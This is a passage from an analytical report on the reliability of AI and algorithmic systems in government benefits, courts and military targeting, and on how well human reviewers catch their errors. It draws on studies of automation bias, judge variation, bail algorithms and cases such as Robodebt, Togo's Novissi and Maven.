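| GPT-4o | No | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT website (GPT-3.5) | No | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini website (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | No | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, SNAP | Yes | 4.2 to 4.8, by state | 1.7 to 3.2, by state |
| GPT-4o, Medicaid | Yes | 4.3 to 5.0, by state | 2.3 to 3.0, by state |

Incomplete answers can be as harmful as false ones. When the researchers asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o listed an age range of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrolment in a work programme among the criteria. It had apparently applied rules for particular groups to everyone. A 30-year-old parent who believed this answer might never have applied, in which case the state would have had no record of a refusal.

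The method probably explains some of the omissions. The researchers' software divided each manual into short passages and gave the model the ones that seemed closest to the question. This works well for a question about one income limit, but a full list of conditions may be scattered over hundreds of pages. California's SNAP manual had 1,395 pages. Newer models can take in far more text at once and should miss less. Two reviewers who were not experts in state policy gave the scores, so small differences between states mean little.

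A better model would still depend on the documents it was given. In California's Medicaid plan, officials had sometimes crossed out revoked rules by hand on scanned pages. The Texas Medicaid guide left out its sections on income and resources and linked to them on another page, so even a model that read the guide perfectly could not get the income limit from it.

Small errors also add up when a decision depends on many conditions. If a model applies each of ten conditions correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent accuracy per condition, that figure rises to 99 percent. Across a million claims, this would still leave about 10,000 people with at least one error in their case.

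An agency can reduce this risk by using the model to write the program instead of asking it to decide each claim. Staff can compare the code with the law and test it on past cases, and the code will give identical claims the same answer. The Georgetown researchers also tested models on this task and concluded that the models can help turn policy into code, but that complex rules still require expert knowledge and human oversight. The models they tested were from 2024, and current ones are much better at programming. Staff still need to check the code against the law, because a perfectly written program can apply an unlawful rule, as Robodebt did with its averaging formula.

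Harris (2025), in *AI in Government*, proposes that agencies use only explainable systems for consequential decisions and keep general-purpose models for low-risk work such as fixing grammar. Harris argues that language models rarely give reproducible results and can generate reasons for an answer after the fact, which makes errors harder to trace. New York City's chatbot for businesses, for example, told landlords they could refuse tenants on rental assistance, although city law forbids this. The city later changed the chatbot to redirect questions outside its scope.

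Harris is right that being able to trace an error is valuable, but is too confident that older systems are kept in check. Robodebt's formula was easy to explain, yet the government still used it for years. The proposal would also rule out some uses that seem safe, such as having a model search a long medical file for evidence in a claimant's favour and show an official the page it is on.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and fully autonomous weapons

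The reliability of current models was also at issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. The military was already using Claude on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

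In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that leading models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

Pentagon officials said they had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. They argued that the law and military policy already governed such decisions, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

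The Pentagon's argument was about who should decide, so it did little to answer Amodei's point about reliability. Both sides could be right, since a model may be too unreliable to choose targets alone and a company's terms of use may still be a poor substitute for a law that applies to every supplier. The restriction also left a large gap, because Claude could help identify targets as long as a person formally approved them, and neither side's position would have prevented officers from approving a list without checking it.

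On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation. After the two rulings, Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the litigation continued.

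### Which failures would a better model remove?

A more capable model helps most when the material it receives already contains the correct answer, and much less when the evidence is missing or someone has given the system the wrong task.

| Failure | Would a better model remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a clear cargo manifest | Probably | Attaching the manifest to the report |
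| Taking the wrong number from a contract | Mostly | Looking up the value in a database |
| Assessing a contract from its first 2,500 words | Yes, if the program supplies the full text | Rejecting files that are cut short |
| Leaving conditions out of a benefit rule | Largely, if the manual is complete | Testing the answers on past cases |
| Guessing when the file has a gap | Only if the model is also better at admitting ignorance | Sending incomplete files to staff |
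| Working out fortnightly income from an annual total | No | Payslips |
| Cancelling support services that a hospital needs | Partly | Clear instructions from people who know the hospital |
| Applying an unlawful rule | No | Legal advice that officials must follow |
| Bypassing warnings about old data, as before the Minab strike | No | A rule that blocks the strike until someone checks |

A better model can also increase the total number of mistakes if officials use it for more decisions. The VA receives more than two million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one, according to a 2025 email from a senior official to DOGE. With a pilot of AI and other improvements, the department had decided 3 percent of recent claims in less than 30 days, and the official wanted to raise that to 30 percent and beyond. If a system decided 3 percent of two million claims and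 got 5 percent of those wrong, it would make 3,000 mistakes. A system that decided 30 percent of the claims and got only 1 percent of those wrong would make 6,000. Many more veterans would get a quick and correct answer, but the department would need to be ready for twice as many appeals.

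## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Governments often answer worries about faulty software by promising that a person checks its output. Britain's benefits department, the American states that screen food aid cases with AI and the Israel Defense Forces all say this. In studies, reviewers have resisted from about a third to more than nine-tenths of bad advice, depending largely on the conditions they work in.

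Automation bias takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a machine's bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves a fraud flag even though the claimant's payslips are in the file. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine has not reported it, as when American targeting staff relied on Maven to flag inconsistent records before the strike in Minab. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*.

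### When does a review reduce errors?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 of the wrong ones but also reject 45 (5 percent) of the 900 right ones. If each wrongly rejected recommendation counts as an error, the review raises the total from 100 errors to 115: the 70 that reviewers missed and the 45 they added.

Human review may still be worthwhile, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose each recommendation is to stop a benefit, and wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad as missing a fraud. The 30 wrongful stoppages that reviewers prevent outweigh the 45 frauds they miss by six to one. If rejecting a recommendation only leads to a telephone call, the 45 good ones that reviewers reject are delayed rather than lost.

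In general, write e for the share of recommendations that are wrong, c for the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and r for the share of right ones that they reject. A review lowers the number of errors only if:

c × e > r × (1 − e)

In the example, reviewers would have to catch more than 45 percent of the wrong recommendations. Better software makes the condition harder to meet, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations to reject by mistake:

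| Per 1,000 recommendations | Software wrong 10 percent of the time | Software wrong 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 70 | 7 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 45 | About 50 |
| Errors after review | 115 | About 57 |

Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than 100 studies of people working with AI, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), fits this pattern. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever was better alone. The combination did worse than the better one alone where the AI outperformed the people, but did better where it didn't. A pair that does worse than the AI may still do better than an unaided person, so the survey is not an argument against giving officials software.

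### Why a second pair of eyes may not help

A well-known experiment published in 1999 tested both forms of automation bias in a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its danger zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned those students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map never were.

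The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Yet students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent.

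Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, although Aviation Today (2000) said the findings should cause alarm about cockpit design. Removing the aid would have prevented one kind of mistake but caused more of another.

Agencies often respond to errors by requiring a second reviewer to sign off. If two reviewers each independently caught 30 percent of 100 errors, 49 would remain, compared with 70 after one reviewer. Skitka's next experiment gives reason to doubt that agencies would get this benefit. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a supervisor has other work.

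Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

In a study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that those who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create this feeling, it had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there, so an official's sincere claim to have checked a file is weak evidence that they did.

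### How soldiers and civilians respond to bad targeting advice

People may defer more when they cannot test the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments simulating drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants did not know its opinions were random.

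When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their accuracy in these cases fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The participants may have been reasonable to follow the robot. The mark had disappeared, they were unsure what they had seen, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a reason to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real targeting procedures, so the percentages can't be applied to an air force. Still, the results suggest that an officer who can't examine the underlying intelligence is a poor safeguard.

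Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The answer was often visible from features such as the shape of the aircraft's tail. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most.

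Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers had randomly made some of the advice right and some wrong, so changing an answer was often the correct response. Three-quarters of the participants also scored below about a third of the maximum for AI background, so the upper end of the curve is based on few people.

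A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured responses to wrong advice separately. It gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and skill in the practice rounds.

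Both groups did far better than Skitka's students. The cadets' training may explain their advantage over the public, but the study can't prove it because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which may matter more in an operations room where staff wait for alerts.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right and the cadet had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 that the paper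 counts.

### Do officials follow advice selectively?

Officials may also accept or reject advice according to whom it concerns. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants evaluated a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in this experiment.

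Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's result is easy to reconcile with Skitka's, because Skitka compared people with and without an aid, while they compared two sources of advice. People may rely too much on both sources. If so, replacing a bad algorithm with a bad consultant's report would not help.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment, which used civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful about discrimination.

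Selective review of this kind could make a fair system unfair. Suppose software wrongly flags 50 people from the majority and 50 from a minority, and reviewers clear 40 of the majority but only 10 of the minority. The review halves the number of errors, but a wrongly flagged member of the minority is now four times as likely to face an investigation. An agency that measured only the overall catch rate would consider the review a success.

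### Child welfare workers and the faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how officials handle wrong scores in real work. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. The software applied the label "mandatory" to cases with the highest risk that a child would be removed from home, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

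Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done across 11,802 referrals.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all the cases labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels, only modestly more than the 34 percent of labels they rejected overall.

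Staff did much better when the software underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The later investigations supported their judgement, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families in the underestimated group and to 15 percent of the others.

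This is good evidence that reviewers can correct for errors of omission, which Skitka's training had failed to reduce. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would respond to a wildly misleading system. It also compares the displayed score with the one the software should have calculated, and even the correctly calculated score may have been wrong about the child.

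De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. Staff had heard the call, and they had the time and access to check the original records, which still contained the missing information. They had also learned to judge cases before the county introduced the score, and a worker hired afterwards might not have the same skill.

### What went wrong on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot batteries?

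Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer warning of an American missile launch. He correctly judged the warning false and did not pass it on to his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, warns against taking comfort from his example, because people also trust automated systems too much. Two other military events show how a person in Petrov's position can fail.

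In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. The system's data was not the main problem, whether the crew rejected it or misread it, and more trust in the system might have saved the passengers.

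During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Patriot software helps to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in this software and partly to its operators' established practice of relying on the automated settings. A crew that believes a missile is approaching has very little time to question the software's classification. The airmen might have survived if the crews had trusted the software less.

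Crews therefore need a quick way to find out whether they or the computer is wrong, such as a second sensor or radio contact with the aircraft. Telling them to be more sceptical of computers would have been the wrong lesson to draw from the *Vincennes*, as would telling them to trust computers after the Patriot accidents. If there is no time to check, the people who set the rules for opening fire have in effect already made the decision.

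### Does requiring a human reviewer make bad systems acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that promising human review can do more harm than making no such promise. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Many let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person is involved. This makes sense only if the person can correct the algorithm's faults, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do so reliably.

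If that is right, the requirement gives officials and the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that it could not have justified on the system's merits alone, because a reviewer is supposed to catch the errors. When the system harms someone, the agency and its supplier can then blame the junior employee who approved the output. Staff involvement also did not prevent errors in Michigan's MiDAS system, where many of the fraud findings that the state later reversed had gone to an investigator.

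Reviewers in Allegheny County and at West Point caught a useful share of errors, which suggests that human review can be worth having even if it is unreliable, as long as agencies don't remove other safeguards because of it. The danger Green describes comes from treating review as a reason to accept a worse system.

Green would still let agencies use algorithms with human reviewers, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then examine the explanation and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

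The proposal's demand for evidence is more valuable than its call for public approval, which offers less protection if officials hide what they know, as they did with Robodebt. An agency that says staff check every case should be able to report how many wrong recommendations those staff catch.

### What do reviewers need?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that reviewers need to understand when something is wrong and have enough control to act on it, along with time, resources and clear responsibilities. They also say the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". Existing studies support some conditions better than others, and no experiment has tested them all together in a government office.

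Agencies are most tempted to cut the time allowed for review, because proper review uses up much of the time that automation saves. If an official takes 40 minutes to decide a case unaided and 30 minutes to check the software's recommendation properly, the software saves a quarter of the official's time. An agency that has promised to save 90 percent has left four minutes for each review. The 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described for Lavender would be far worse, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried reviews were probably incorrect.

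Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. According to Policy Options, Canada's immigration department rejected an application for permanent residence after a generative AI tool invented the applicant's job duties. The department says its tools summarise documents but do not reject applications or recommend rejection. That gives applicants little protection if an official relies on the summary. A reviewer could have noticed the invented duties by checking the applicant's own documents, but not by reading only the summary.

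Reviewers with good information can still miss errors. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions. They were also busy with the joystick, which is a reason to give reviewers not only better evidence but also fewer tasks at once.

Reviewers must be able to reject the software's recommendations in practice, not just on paper. In Allegheny County, staff could close a "mandatory" case with a supervisor's approval, and they did so about a third of the time. This suggests that an extra step does not always stop people from disagreeing with software. It might stop them if managers count rejections against staff, or if only rejections need a written reason. Asking staff for a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation would remove the second deterrent.

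Feedback tells reviewers whether their scepticism is justified. Holbrook's participants never learned that the robot's advice was random, so they could not adjust. Officials who approve benefit refusals are in a similar position if appeals go to another office and nobody tells them which ones succeed. Reviewers who hear only about the frauds they missed will learn to accept more flags, including wrong ones.

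People made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. Someone who has approved 500 good recommendations in a row may stop looking for a bad one. An agency could mix in a few cases with known errors to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch, as long as it removed those cases before they affected anyone.

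Some mistakes are almost invisible in a single file, such as when an AI tool gave many of the veterans' contracts the same value. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend that some people check individual outputs while others monitor the system's results over time and have the power to change the system.

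## Would people have decided better without the machine?

Many officials are overworked, and two of them can reach opposite conclusions about similar cases. An agency that rejects an inadequate AI system may therefore go back to people who do no better. Critics of automated decisions often have in mind a more careful official, with time to read the whole file.

### The same claim before different judges

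American immigration judges decide whether people who fear persecution may stay in the country. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 judges. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. Gaps of this size persist. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one judge in San Francisco granted 4.8 percent of claims over about six years and another granted 97.1 percent.

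Judges in different cities hear different kinds of cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) therefore compares only judges in the same court, where the government says it assigns cases at random. If it does, each judge who hears enough cases should get about the same share of deserving applicants. (Some judges handle specialised lists of cases, which weakens the comparison.)

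These gaps put a lower limit on how often the judges are wrong. If every claim has one right answer and a share d of applicants deserve asylum, a judge who grants it to a share g must be wrong in at least |g − d| of cases. The error rates of two judges with the same mix of cases therefore add up to at least the difference between their grant rates, whatever d is. For the two Miami judges that difference is 83 percentage points, so on average they were wrong in at least 41.5 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. These two judges were extreme examples, and the court as a whole may have done much better.

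Disability claims show a smaller gap. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that a typical claimant's chance of winning an appeal was up to 46 percentage points higher with a lenient judge (at the 95th percentile) than with a strict one (at the 5th). The estimate allowed for differences such as the claimant's age and impairment. By the same reasoning, those two judges would be wrong in at least 23 percent of typical cases on average. The gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, which officials credited to training and quality checks, so software is not the only way to make decisions more consistent.

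Appeals don't necessarily show which judge is right. *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) reports that one disability judge allowed 91 percent of claims while another in the same office allowed 21 percent. Yet for most of the 24 judges with the highest and lowest rates, the agency's Appeals Council agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed. The Council checks whether there is enough evidence for a decision and whether the judge made a legal error, so two opposite decisions on the same claim could both pass.

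A conventional program would remove such differences, and Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that a program like this may also be easier to correct than a person. But a program that refused every claim would also be consistent, even though many of its decisions could be wrong.

People's decisions can also become more alike without becoming more accurate. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94 percent of asylum cases in June 2026. Many judges had been dismissed or had resigned, but of the 130 who decided cases throughout the 2021 to 2026 fiscal years, three-quarters also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. Different cases or new policies may explain part of the change. Even so, having many human judges protects less against a shared mistake than their past disagreements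 suggest.

### What would an algorithm have done about bail?

Mullainathan, one of the economists who calculated the social return on government algorithms, argues that American judges release many high-risk defendants before trial while jailing low-risk ones. The evidence comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions. In one simulation, using an algorithm to choose which defendants to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

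Comparing an algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might jail someone after hearing a threat in court, and the algorithm might recommend release because the threat is not in its data. A comparison limited to people the judges released would miss this mistake.

Differences between judges help with part of the problem. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 76 do. Researchers know what all 900 did after release, so they can calculate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen 100 of them to jail. If 30 of those 100 committed a crime, the remaining 800 include 60 who did, 16 fewer than among the strict judge's 800. The comparison keeps the number released the same because any judge can reduce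 crime before trial by jailing more people.

The method does not work for people whom even the lenient judge jailed. To simulate releasing them, researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved from how similar people behaved when released. The larger the share of these jailed people in a simulation, the more its result depends on that estimate.

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violent crime in particular. The simulated gains are strong evidence that judges could rank defendants better, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a courtroom, where judges could overrule the algorithm.

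### Finding the poorest people in Togo during a pandemic

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, began a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, when its COVID-19 lockdown stopped many people from working. The government had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. At first it used the voter roll to pay people in informal jobs around the capital, Lomé. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (its smallest administrative areas).

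Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to do this, and they describe how in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the poorest cantons. They then surveyed thousands of phone users and trained a model to predict poverty from how people used their phones. The government had enough money for 29 percent of people in the chosen cantons, so the model had to find the poorest 29 percent.

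The researchers tested several methods on the same survey data. They also simulated a national programme using an earlier household survey. The table shows each method's *exclusion error*, the share of the poorest 29 percent that it missed.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53 percent | 50 percent |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 percent | 55 percent |
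| Poorest cantons | 67 percent | 52 percent |
| Informal jobs, as in Lomé | 78 percent | 76 percent |
| Poorest occupations | 59 percent | 48 percent |
| Random choice | 70 percent | 71 percent |
| Ten-question poverty index | No data | 40 percent |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37 percent |

The model missed more than half of the people it was meant to find, but it was the best method available for the rural programme. It would have reached 470 of every 1,000 of the poorest people, compared with 390 for choosing whole prefectures. In the national simulation, paying agricultural workers did slightly better than the model.

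A proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from facts such as what it owns, would have done better still. It would have missed 37 percent of the poorest people nationally. But to use one, Togo would have needed a full registry with recent information on every household. The 37 percent figure also assumes a perfectly calibrated test, and real ones become less accurate as they age. The phone model's precision also fell by 10 to 14 percent when its data were about 18 months old, which cancelled most of its advantage over choosing people by area.

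Most of the barriers to getting the money came before the model selected recipients. Only about 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 28 percent of those who tried failed. Someone with no access to a phone could not receive the money, and in the earlier household survey, 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to miss poor women than poor men, but their test covered only households with phone records.

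Later studies support using phone data as a substitute when better records are missing. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found that in Afghanistan, phone data identified very poor households with phones nearly as accurately as measures of their possessions or spending did. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing the poorest 22,000 of 106,000 households in Bangladesh to receive US$300 each. The proxy means test was again the most accurate, but phone data became more cost-effective when a programme had to screen many households for each one it could pay.

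Suppose surveying a household costs US$10. Screening all 106,000 households would cost US$1.06 million, about 16 percent of the US$6.6 million in payments. Screening a million households for the same payments would cost US$10 million, more than the aid. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes.

### Kunduz, Kabul and the case for protective AI

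People have also made disastrous targeting mistakes without an algorithm. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, because the crew mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said the crew had sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters a minute before firing. Staff there had access to a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but did not notice the match. A simple program could have compared the coordinates with the list in less than a second.

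In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The military had mistaken an aid worker's car for one carrying explosives. The Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role (Margulies, 2023, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, point out that the military studied a suspect's movements for signs of a threat but had no matching process for finding signs that the person was harmless. With such a process, the military might have recognised one of the car's stops as the office of the driver's aid organisation.

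Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military. They drew on an analysis of several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, and proposed starting with four uses of AI:

- warning that people have entered the area around a target
- comparing the latest images with those used to estimate civilian deaths
- noticing that operators have begun following the wrong vehicle
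- recognising protective symbols such as the red cross

Some of these could have helped in Kabul. The main obstacle, they argued, was that armed forces were not asking for tools designed to protect civilians. A precision-guided bomb, for example, does not protect civilians whom an officer has mistaken for fighters. Since the strike in Minab, US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, a step toward what they wanted.

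Armed forces would also have to measure whether such tools save lives. In *Maven's dawn*, the journalist Shabibi (2026) describes how Maven's image recognition found a vehicle that people had missed during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. The software detected the vehicle correctly, but if the three men were civilians, nobody had established who was in it.

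Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The timing does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year.

### What would a fair comparison count?

A fair comparison requires people and software to decide the same cases, or at least similar ones assigned at random. Researchers could compare methods for Novissi because they applied each one to the same people. Australia's Robodebt scheme does not allow this comparison because officers reviewed the most suspicious files before the automated system processed the rest.

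Wrongful refusals matter as well as wrongful approvals. A strict disability judge may look accurate to an auditor who checks only the claims that judge allowed. The SNAP payment error rate also leaves out people whom a state wrongly refused.

Software that makes fewer mistakes than officials can still leave more people with a wrong decision after appeals. Suppose officials get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and appeals correct 60 of those, which leaves 40 people with a wrong decision. Suppose software gets only 60 wrong, but nobody can explain its reasons, so appeals correct just 12. That leaves 48 people with a wrong decision.

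Switching to software with a lower average error rate can also leave one group worse off. Suppose officials are wrong about 10 percent of everyone, while software is wrong about 2 percent of most people and 32 percent of a minority that makes up a tenth of claimants. The software's overall error rate is only 5 percent, but members of the minority are more than three times as likely to get a wrong decision as before. An agency that knew about the problem could send the minority's cases to staff and keep the software for everyone else. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) notes a problem of this general kind in Togo, where the model's performance differed between regions.

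The value of speed depends on the decision. In Togo, a more accurate registry that arrived after the lockdown would have been little use to people who needed food during it. In war, *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) warns that AI can produce potential targets faster than people can properly check them. As with the veterans' disability claims, there could then be more mistakes in total even if the error rate fell. The extra strikes may also kill bystanders even when the target is right.

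### Where no fair comparison exists

The child protection trial described earlier is among the fairest tests available, because chance determined which families' scores the social workers could see. It compared decisions social workers made with a score to decisions they made without one, so it can't show directly how well the software would have done alone.

Nobody can reliably check whether an asylum decision was right. Judges rarely learn what happened to the people they sent home, and people allowed to stay never face the danger they described. A model trained on past decisions might reduce the differences between judges, but no one could tell from those records whether it was more accurate than they were.

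The evidence is weakest for military targeting. The US military has not disclosed how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven. In Gaza, officers had previously built cases by hand against senior commanders, while Lavender mainly marked junior militants, so even reliable error rates for both methods would not show which was better. The mistaken strikes in Kunduz and Kabul show that people can fail terribly without such software, but two cases are too few to show how often they do.

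## How can an agency find out beforehand whether a system is good enough?

An agency can learn a great deal about a system before anyone loses money or liberty because of it. Australia launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating its pilots. Amsterdam was far more careful with Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications.

### A sequence of tests

The steps below begin with the cheapest and least risky, so that an agency can drop a bad system early.

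1. State the decision and the tolerable error. "Find fraud" is too vague to test. "Choose claims for a telephone call, with at least one call in three uncovering a wrong payment" can be tested.
2. Measure how often staff get the same decision wrong now. Several officials can judge the same files without seeing each other's answers, and a senior team can recheck a random sample in depth.
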